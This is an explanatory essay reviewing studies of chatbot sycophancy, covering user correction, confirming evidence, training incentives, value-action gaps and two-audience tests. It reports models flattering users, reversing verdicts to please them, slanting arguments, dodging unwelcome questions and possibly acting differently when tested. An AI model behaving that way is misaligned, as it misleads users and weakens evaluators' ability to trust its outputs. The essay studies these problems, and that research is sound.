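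Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people correct for the agreeableness they expect from chatbots. Suppose a woman thinks a house is worth more than the asking price, and a chatbot adds £10,000 to its honest estimate to please her. If she knows that it usually does this, she can subtract £10,000 to recover the honest estimate. If a new version adds £20,000 and she still subtracts £10,000, she will be left with a figure £10,000 above the honest estimate. The roofer in the cheap-talk model could defeat such a correction by exaggerating more, but a chatbot has no commission to give it a reason to do so. In line with this explanation, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first inclination than people who used it less, though frequent users may differ from others in many ways.

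These findings conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues much less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Both found that a more agreeable chatbot leaves people closer to their original views than a less agreeable one does.

The tasks also differ in what the chatbot can contribute. It may well know more than the user about tax or probability, but in a quarrel it has only the user's side of the story. People also have more to lose by admitting that they wronged a friend than by changing their estimate of a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral choices, and people converged on these about as much as on the rest, but deciding how much of $3 to give away is quite different from deciding whether to apologise.

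Findings still conflict on whether people want chatbots to agree with them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were more willing to return to a sycophantic adviser, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic chatbot again. Naveed and Fain's results suggest how both findings could be true. People may dislike a chatbot that criticises them and still not want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide.

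### How agreeable examples create certainty

Users can correct for a chatbot's slant only if they know about it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that a chatbot is choosing evidence to suit them.

Suppose a man is trying to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. He thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers going up by two" or "any even numbers". Say 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. He guesses the narrow rule, and a chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits his guess. If he assumes the chatbot picked it at random from all the sequences the true rule allows, it is ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 10, compared with 1 in 100). His estimate that the narrow rule is right should then rise from 50%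 to 91%, and to 99% after a second such example. But the chatbot would have offered sequences that fit his guess under either rule, so the examples don't favor either one and he should have stayed at 50%.

Suppose many people start with the same beliefs, and half of them guess each rule. After one example, those who guessed the narrow rule are 91% sure of it. Those who guessed the broad rule get a random sequence of even numbers, which usually rules out the narrow one, so on average they give it only a 9% chance. The average confidence in the narrow rule across everyone is still 50%. The group is no closer to the truth, although nearly everyone in it is more certain. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays the same for any set of possible rules, and the result doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking.

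Then 557 people played the game. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, which is broader than most people's first guess. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
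| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People who used either one became slightly more confident, but very few were right. Random examples clearly led more people to the right answer than the ordinary chatbot did, while the difference between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. The game exaggerates the danger because its obvious first guess is wrong. Examples that fit a person's first guess do little harm when that guess is right.

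Another group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking but not told which examples to choose. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise doesn't seem to have made people do worse than they did with the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A one-sided choice of evidence may influence what people believe more than compliments do, although compliments are the most obvious part of sycophancy.

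### Whether users notice

A user normally sees only how a chatbot responds to her own view, since she has no reason to ask the same question while pretending to hold the opposite one. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, then asked again in new conversations, stating a preference for the opposite of each model's usual answer. The models reversed their answers in 5% to 56% of cases. More capable models did so less often, and reversals were more common on education and relationships than on health or the environment.

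The researchers then trained programs to recognise a reversal from the reply alone. Given one reversed reply and one that wasn't, the best type of program would pick out the reversed one about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had been told not to mention the user's preference, which removed the easiest clue. If software trained on thousands of examples does no better than this, a user is unlikely to do well with a single reply.

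A model that reverses its verdict less often can still be sycophantic by choosing arguments that suit the user, which is harder to spot than a change of mind. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this slant has not changed significantly since 2024.

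Users don't always notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment in which novices worked on a technical problem with two chatbots, 12 of the 24 participants noticed no difference between the more and less sycophantic one. But when the researchers asked about chatbots in everyday life, half recalled one that had given inconsistent answers to agree with them. Sycophancy seems easier to notice when it makes a chatbot contradict itself than when the chatbot agrees consistently.

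Users may even mistake steady agreement for impartiality. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. People usually regard their own view of a quarrel as fair, so an adviser who repeats it will seem fair too.

Some users notice the sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' online discussions of ChatGPT. In about 9% of the discussions, users expressed serious concerns about sycophancy, such as that it could validate harmful thoughts. Some had realised that feedback is meaningless if a chatbot will endorse any position. Others valued the validation and thought it had improved someone's mental health. People who discuss chatbots online have probably thought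 about them more than most, so these discussions can't show how many users overall notice sycophancy.

People may correct for sycophancy, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, even though many fail to notice it. Someone who knows that chatbots tend to flatter can discount what they say without being able to tell which replies are flattery. A general discount will be too small for an unusually sycophantic chatbot, and people may not apply it when the flattery concerns their own conduct.

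### What agreement makes persuasive

Agreement improves people's opinion of the chatbot and makes them less likely to doubt the view they already hold. In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions of the chatbot. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. An agreeable chatbot may do less to strengthen people's beliefs than to keep them from hearing doubts that another adviser would have raised.

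There is little evidence that agreeing with users helps a chatbot persuade them of a new view. If it did, supportive remarks should make people more receptive to the criticism that comes with them. Conlon and Schwardmann found that opposing arguments and facts had no more influence in conversations where the chatbot also gave more support. They didn't vary the mix of support and opposition experimentally, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it fits Eder and colleagues' finding that opinions moved no further towards a chatbot that took the user's side, although people thought it more persuasive.

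In all these cases, however, the researchers measured the chatbot's influence on the same subject it had agreed with people about. Trust could also carry over from one subject to another. In the experiment with coloured shapes, people gave more weight to political allies on a question that had nothing to do with politics. Similarly, a chatbot that has taken a woman's side against her sister for a month might have more influence when she asks about her pension, even if she has no opinion on it yet. It would have the opportunity to influence her if she kept asking it for advice, and after three weeks Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to a sycophantic chatbot as to their friends and family. To find out whether they would also be easier to persuade, researchers would have to let a chatbot agree with people on one subject and then measure its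 influence on another.

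## Whether an AI system's expressed values predict what it does

A woman whose chatbot has sided with her against her sister for a month may feel that it shares her values. Before she follows its advice about her pension, she needs to know how it will weigh safety against income in cases she hasn't raised yet. Its past agreement helps her predict this only if a chatbot with different priorities would have agreed with her less often, which depends largely on how its developers trained it.

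### How training rewards agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that chatbots adjust their answers to the user. The five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, commented more favourably on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user questioned an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

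To test whether human ratings encouraged this, they examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

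A preference that small can still have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training enlarges it. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a user's false belief earn one reward, all answers that correct it earn another, and the rewards reflect raters' preferences exactly. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^k

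where k is larger the more strongly training favours highly rated answers. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief half the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If k is 1, the chatbot will end up agreeing 55% of the time. If k is 10, it will agree 88% of the time. A chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time to begin with would rise to just 7%, so training does the most damage where the chatbot could easily have gone either way.

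Raters may also prefer corrections, in which case the same pressure reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions on which a user had suggested something false, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Sharma and colleagues had also found that some kinds of sycophancy grew during reinforcement learning while others didn't, and that some sycophancy was present before it began.

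The most recent evidence further weakens the explanation from ratings. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded users' claims as well as the answers. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one in three collections of ratings.

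| Source of the ratings | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters working for Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often preferred agreement most when the user was right. When users made unsound claims about morals or their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena's voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, but Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training produces more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistaken claim. The Chatbot Arena result is consistent with this, but the two datasets differ in many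 other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these ratings, and the arithmetic above shows that a weak preference can matter if training optimizes for it strongly enough. Ratings are probably one cause of sycophancy, more important in some conversations than in others.

The models that now do some of the rating may be another cause. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking guides for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model with 20 such guides, and other copies with guides that put the opposite value first. The first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second with 36.9%. The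 difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how a developer could make a chatbot sycophantic while only trying to make it supportive.

### Mirrored values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often Claude expresses the same values as the person it is talking to. They used 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025 in which Claude's answers depended more on judgment than on facts. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations. Claude labelled the values on each side, counting anything that seemed to guide a reply, from "healthy boundaries" to "historical accuracy". Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations and resisted them in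 about 5%. Where the user had stated a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of supportive conversations, 15.3% of those in which it offered another way of looking at the matter, and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted.

These figures don't show how far Claude adapts to its users. Some of the pattern follows from the labels, since a reply that supports a person's values will tend to express them. The subject of the conversation can also lead both the user and Claude to express the same value. Authenticity, the value people stated most often, came up most in conversations about marketing, fiction and career materials. Someone who asks for an authentic cover letter and gets one has learned that Claude can follow a request. To measure adaptation, the researchers would need to know which values Claude would have expressed if the user hadn't stated any. They leave open whether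 the mirroring is good service or sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to this comparison by keeping the user's message fixed and changing the information the model had about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages, each containing a claim that a chatbot shouldn't simply endorse, and sent them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. The sender's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase appeared in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

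The senders were fictional and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so these results can't show how often chatbots agree inappropriately in ordinary use. They suggest that agreement is weaker evidence when it comes from a chatbot that knows a lot about its user, even though that chatbot may seem to understand her best. Without a profile of the sender, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from senders who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it. Someone who wants a chatbot's agreement to be informative therefore has reason to make clear that she would accept a different answer.

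### Questionnaire answers and choices

She could also ask the chatbot what it values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had models write responses to each request, each expressing a different value. The ten models repeatedly chose one response out of four. This gave each model one profile of how strongly it endorsed each value and another of how often it chose responses expressing that value.

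The value profiles drawn from models' questionnaire answers and from their choices correlated at only 0.32 on average, so a model's answers accounted for about 10% of the variation in what it chose. For 47 people who did the same tasks, the correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.41. Forest users described a similar mismatch in an agency that seemed to share their values but didn't always act on them.

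Judging by their choices, any two models also had almost identical profiles (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00), whereas pairs of people ranged from near agreement (0.98) to strong opposition (−0.79). The average model matched the average person at 0.99. A user with typical priorities may therefore be right to think that a chatbot shares them, though the chatbot's agreement with her isn't what makes her right. A user with unusual priorities would gain little by switching to another of these chatbots. However, models had written all the responses, which may have made their choices more alike. An average over thousands of requests can also hide large differences in particular kinds of case.

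Other studies have found the same gap between stated values and choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the stated values of six models predicted their actions poorly, and that the size of the gap varied with the value, the culture and the topic. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the dialogue they wrote for 4,941 scenarios. The two diverged even when the models reasoned explicitly before writing. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue closed the gap more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

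The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask about the values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models twice, once from abstract questions about which of two values matters more and once from choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, its two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could answer the abstract questions with "equal" or "depends", and the researchers ignored those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing a model to choose between values it doesn't rank firmly seems to add noise, and without those forced choices, its remaining answers can predict what it chooses in the dilemmas fairly well.

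When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. In ordinary use, nobody forces a chatbot to pick one of two options. If a user asks about her pension and the chatbot answers "it depends", she needs to find out what it depends on, and she can't learn that from a ranking of its values.

### Published value documents

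Developers also publish the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Microsoft released a draft code for its models in September 2026. Every reader sees the same text, so these documents can't adapt to the user as a conversation can.

However, these documents record what developers intend, and developers have good reason to publish attractive intentions whatever their models do. The documents also have a lot in common. Mahajan and colleagues took their 16 values, which include truthfulness, privacy, respect and justice, from a list that Yu Ying Chiu and others had compiled from the principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who approves of all 16 has no reason yet to prefer either company's models, and doesn't know what those models will do when telling the truth would invade someone's privacy.

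A specification is most useful where it settles conflicts between principles, but many conflicts remain unsettled. Mahajan and colleagues describe tests in which Jifan Zhang and others gave models cases where principles conflicted. The tests revealed many contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, and models trained on the same specification behaved differently. Frequent disagreement between models was a strong sign that the specification was at fault.

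Getting a model to act on a long list of values is also hard. Mahajan and colleagues added each model's own ranking of the 16 values to its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match its ranking less well, and consistently did so for the Claude models. In an earlier study with shorter lists, the same method improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Developers can train models on their documents instead of just adding them to the instructions, so these results don't show how well Anthropic's constitution works.

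How much a document should change a user's mind depends on how specific it is and whether anyone has compared it with the model's behaviour. A promise to respect users is consistent with almost anything a chatbot might do. A rule that the chatbot must tell users when it declines part of a task is much easier to check, and a developer that publishes such a rule risks embarrassment if its models break it. A draft such as Microsoft's is no evidence about models the company had already trained.

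### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI system's past choices in similar cases are a better guide to what it will do than its general statements. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Freedman and Toni had models from four families choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four qualities, which for the drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. Freedman and Toni used each model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each quality. These weights predicted its choices in 100 new problems 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

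When the models named the quality that had mattered most, it matched the one indicated by the weights only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may occur because the weights simplify how a model chooses. But a user who asks a chatbot why it recommended something can't safely assume that the reason it gives will also guide its next recommendation.

Choices can also reveal tendencies that no single answer would show. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of questions and had each model answer the one it picked. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect size implies that a model would choose the more comfortable of two otherwise similar questions about 86% of the time. Someone chatting with a model doesn't see this because she decides what to ask. A model could answer all her questions honestly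 and still, when left to plan work for her, avoid the parts she wouldn't like to hear about.

Even a model with a long record of making the same choices as people can choose differently in other cases if it reaches its choices in a different way. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people on which of two patients should receive a kidney. When every consideration favored one patient, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and less to how long the patient had waited.

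One part of the study used eight patients, each either young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People usually put age first, but might still choose an old patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other facts. Sixteen of the possible pairs contain one young patient and one old one. A person who chose the old patient only when that patient was better in both other respects would agree with DeepSeek on 15 of those 16 pairs, or 94%. DeepSeek would still go against that person every time a case like the sixteenth came up, even though 94% agreement looks like excellent evidence of shared values.

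The models' answers also showed much less doubt than people's. People chose against the majority in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%, and most models hardly ever chose to flip a coin. Further training on 3,960 decisions by 132 people raised one model's accuracy in predicting those people's other choices from 58% to 77%. After similar training on decisions that included coin flips, models chose coin flips too, but mostly where the person had made a definite choice.

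People, too, reach the same verdict for different reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. In one comparison, patient A had two dependents, a normal weight and five more years of life to gain. Patient B had one dependent, had waited two years longer and could work more hours. Fourteen participants chose A, including the three below. The last column is an inference from the reasons they gave, since the interviewers didn't ask about the case in that column.

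| Participant | Why A should get the kidney | Likely choice if A and B had the same weight and years to gain |
|---|---|---|
| P4 | Years of life come first, then dependents, and A is ahead on both | A, for the extra dependent |
| P15 | A has three advantages and B has two, and A's count for more | Unclear, because A has one important advantage and B has two lesser ones |
| P18 | A gains more years, one or two dependents makes no difference, and two years' extra waiting is too little to matter much | Perhaps B, who has waited longer |

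A model that also chose A would match all three participants, but it couldn't match both P4 and P18 in the altered case. A longer list of verdicts would help separate them only if it included the right cases. The model would also need a suitable way to represent how people weigh considerations. Many computer models of moral judgment give each consideration a fixed weight and add up the results, but half the participants used thresholds or similar rules that don't fit this approach. For example, some counted waiting time only after about five years, when they thought the danger of dying on dialysis became serious. Others cared about a patient's children only if the children were young. Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their views, so they had no settled set of weights to discover.

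### One model, two audiences

A researcher can test whether a chatbot would also have agreed with someone else by giving it the same dilemmas on behalf of two people who disagree. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they looked for reversed verdicts.

In a hypothetical example, users A and B give opposite answers to 100 dilemmas, each with two options. A researcher tells a model what kind of person A is and asks for its verdict on each dilemma, then does the same for B in separate conversations. The model agrees with A on 85 dilemmas and with B on 80.

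Whenever the model gives both users the same verdict, it agrees with exactly one of them. If it never changed its verdict, its agreements with A and B would therefore add up to 100. They add up to 165, and the extra 65 can only come from dilemmas on which it told each user what that user already thought:

verdicts changed to suit the user ≥ agreements with A + agreements with B − number of dilemmas

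The true number could be as high as 80, because the model may also have contradicted both users on some dilemmas, and each of those lowers the total by one.

| Invented model | Agrees with A | Agrees with B | Verdicts changed to suit the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same verdict | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Chooses at random each time | 50 | 50 | About 25 |
| Matches its audience | 85 | 80 | At least 65 |

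The first two models have the same total, so the researcher also needs to compare the verdicts one by one. The random model changes about 50 of them, but only half of those changes please both users, and the rest please neither. Having the same user ask twice would show how much a model's verdicts vary when the audience stays the same.

Agreement from the third model is very weak evidence to A that it shares her priorities. Suppose she thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be this model or one that shares her priorities and would agree with her on 90 of the dilemmas. A single agreement should raise her estimate that the chatbot shares her priorities from 50% to 51%.

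The test works only for questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who is asking, such as who should get a kidney. Good pension advice does depend on the asker, because one person may want a quiet retirement and another may want to sail round the world.

A model can also pass the test without sharing anyone's values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' values with those of people in an international survey. Newer and larger versions of the Qwen model were more consistent than older ones, but further from people. The comparison uses a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, so only the broad pattern is reliable. This needn't contradict *Knowing But Not Doing*, which found that the average model closely matched the average person. The models there ranked the ten values in much the same order as people did but gave more extreme scores.

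Counting verdicts also misses subtler kinds of sycophancy. A model could give A and B the same verdict but supply each with arguments for their own side, as the chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment tended to do. It might also keep its verdict when a user states an opinion outright but shift it when it has a profile of her, or after she has argued with it for an hour.

The most serious limitation is that a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. A hundred dilemmas with two options each don't look much like ordinary conversation. If a model has learned to treat such questions as a test, it may give steadier answers than it would give a user who is upset about her sister. A good score would then describe only its behaviour in tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding the dilemmas in realistic conversations or by studying real ones, as Anthropic did. But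 real users rarely ask matching questions from opposite sides, so clean comparisons get harder as the evidence gets more natural.

### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement from some models is much more informative than agreement from others. Without a profile of the user, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages. Suppose the models at the two extremes both endorse 90% of sound claims (an invented figure). The model with the lowest rate would then be about 500 times as likely to endorse a sound claim as an unsound one, while the model with the highest rate would be less than twice as likely. The two could be equally pleasant to talk to, and a user who was usually right might never notice the difference.

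Consistency seems to be improving in some respects. *VALCON* (2026) measures how consistently a model treats the same value in two different roles. A version of Qwen that reasons before answering scored 98.9%, compared with 71.0% for one that doesn't. But some high scores are misleading. One model did well partly because only 9% of the examples it produced violated a value, which left it little chance to be inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, in tests using tasks that the models then had to carry out. The persistent gap in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* suggests that reasoning helps less when a model has to act on a value than when it only has to judge by one.

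Willingness to disagree is also a useful sign. If training has inclined a chatbot to agree, one that contradicts its user probably isn't echoing her. But the 3% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user's values mostly involved requests for harmful or unethical material, such as hacking techniques. Refusing to help with hacking is evidence that Claude's training has set some limits, but it is weak evidence of how Claude weighs risk in a pension. Disagreement about the pension itself would be more informative, particularly if Claude gave the same advice to someone who wanted to hear the opposite. Even then, it would show only that Claude's advice doesn't depend on pleasing the user, not that its priorities resemble hers.

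Few users could run tests like these, which is the main argument for outside evaluation. An evaluator who doesn't work for the developer has less reason to pick questions that make the model look good, can keep the questions secret so that nobody trains a model on them, and can compare rival models on the same scale. Published results would let users discount agreement from models that agree with everyone and take it more seriously from other models. The results would apply only to the version tested and to similar questions, since a model that gives consistent answers about kidneys may still change its answers about money to suit the user. The woman with the pension would learn most from a test of how her chatbot advises cautious and adventurous savers with the same finances.
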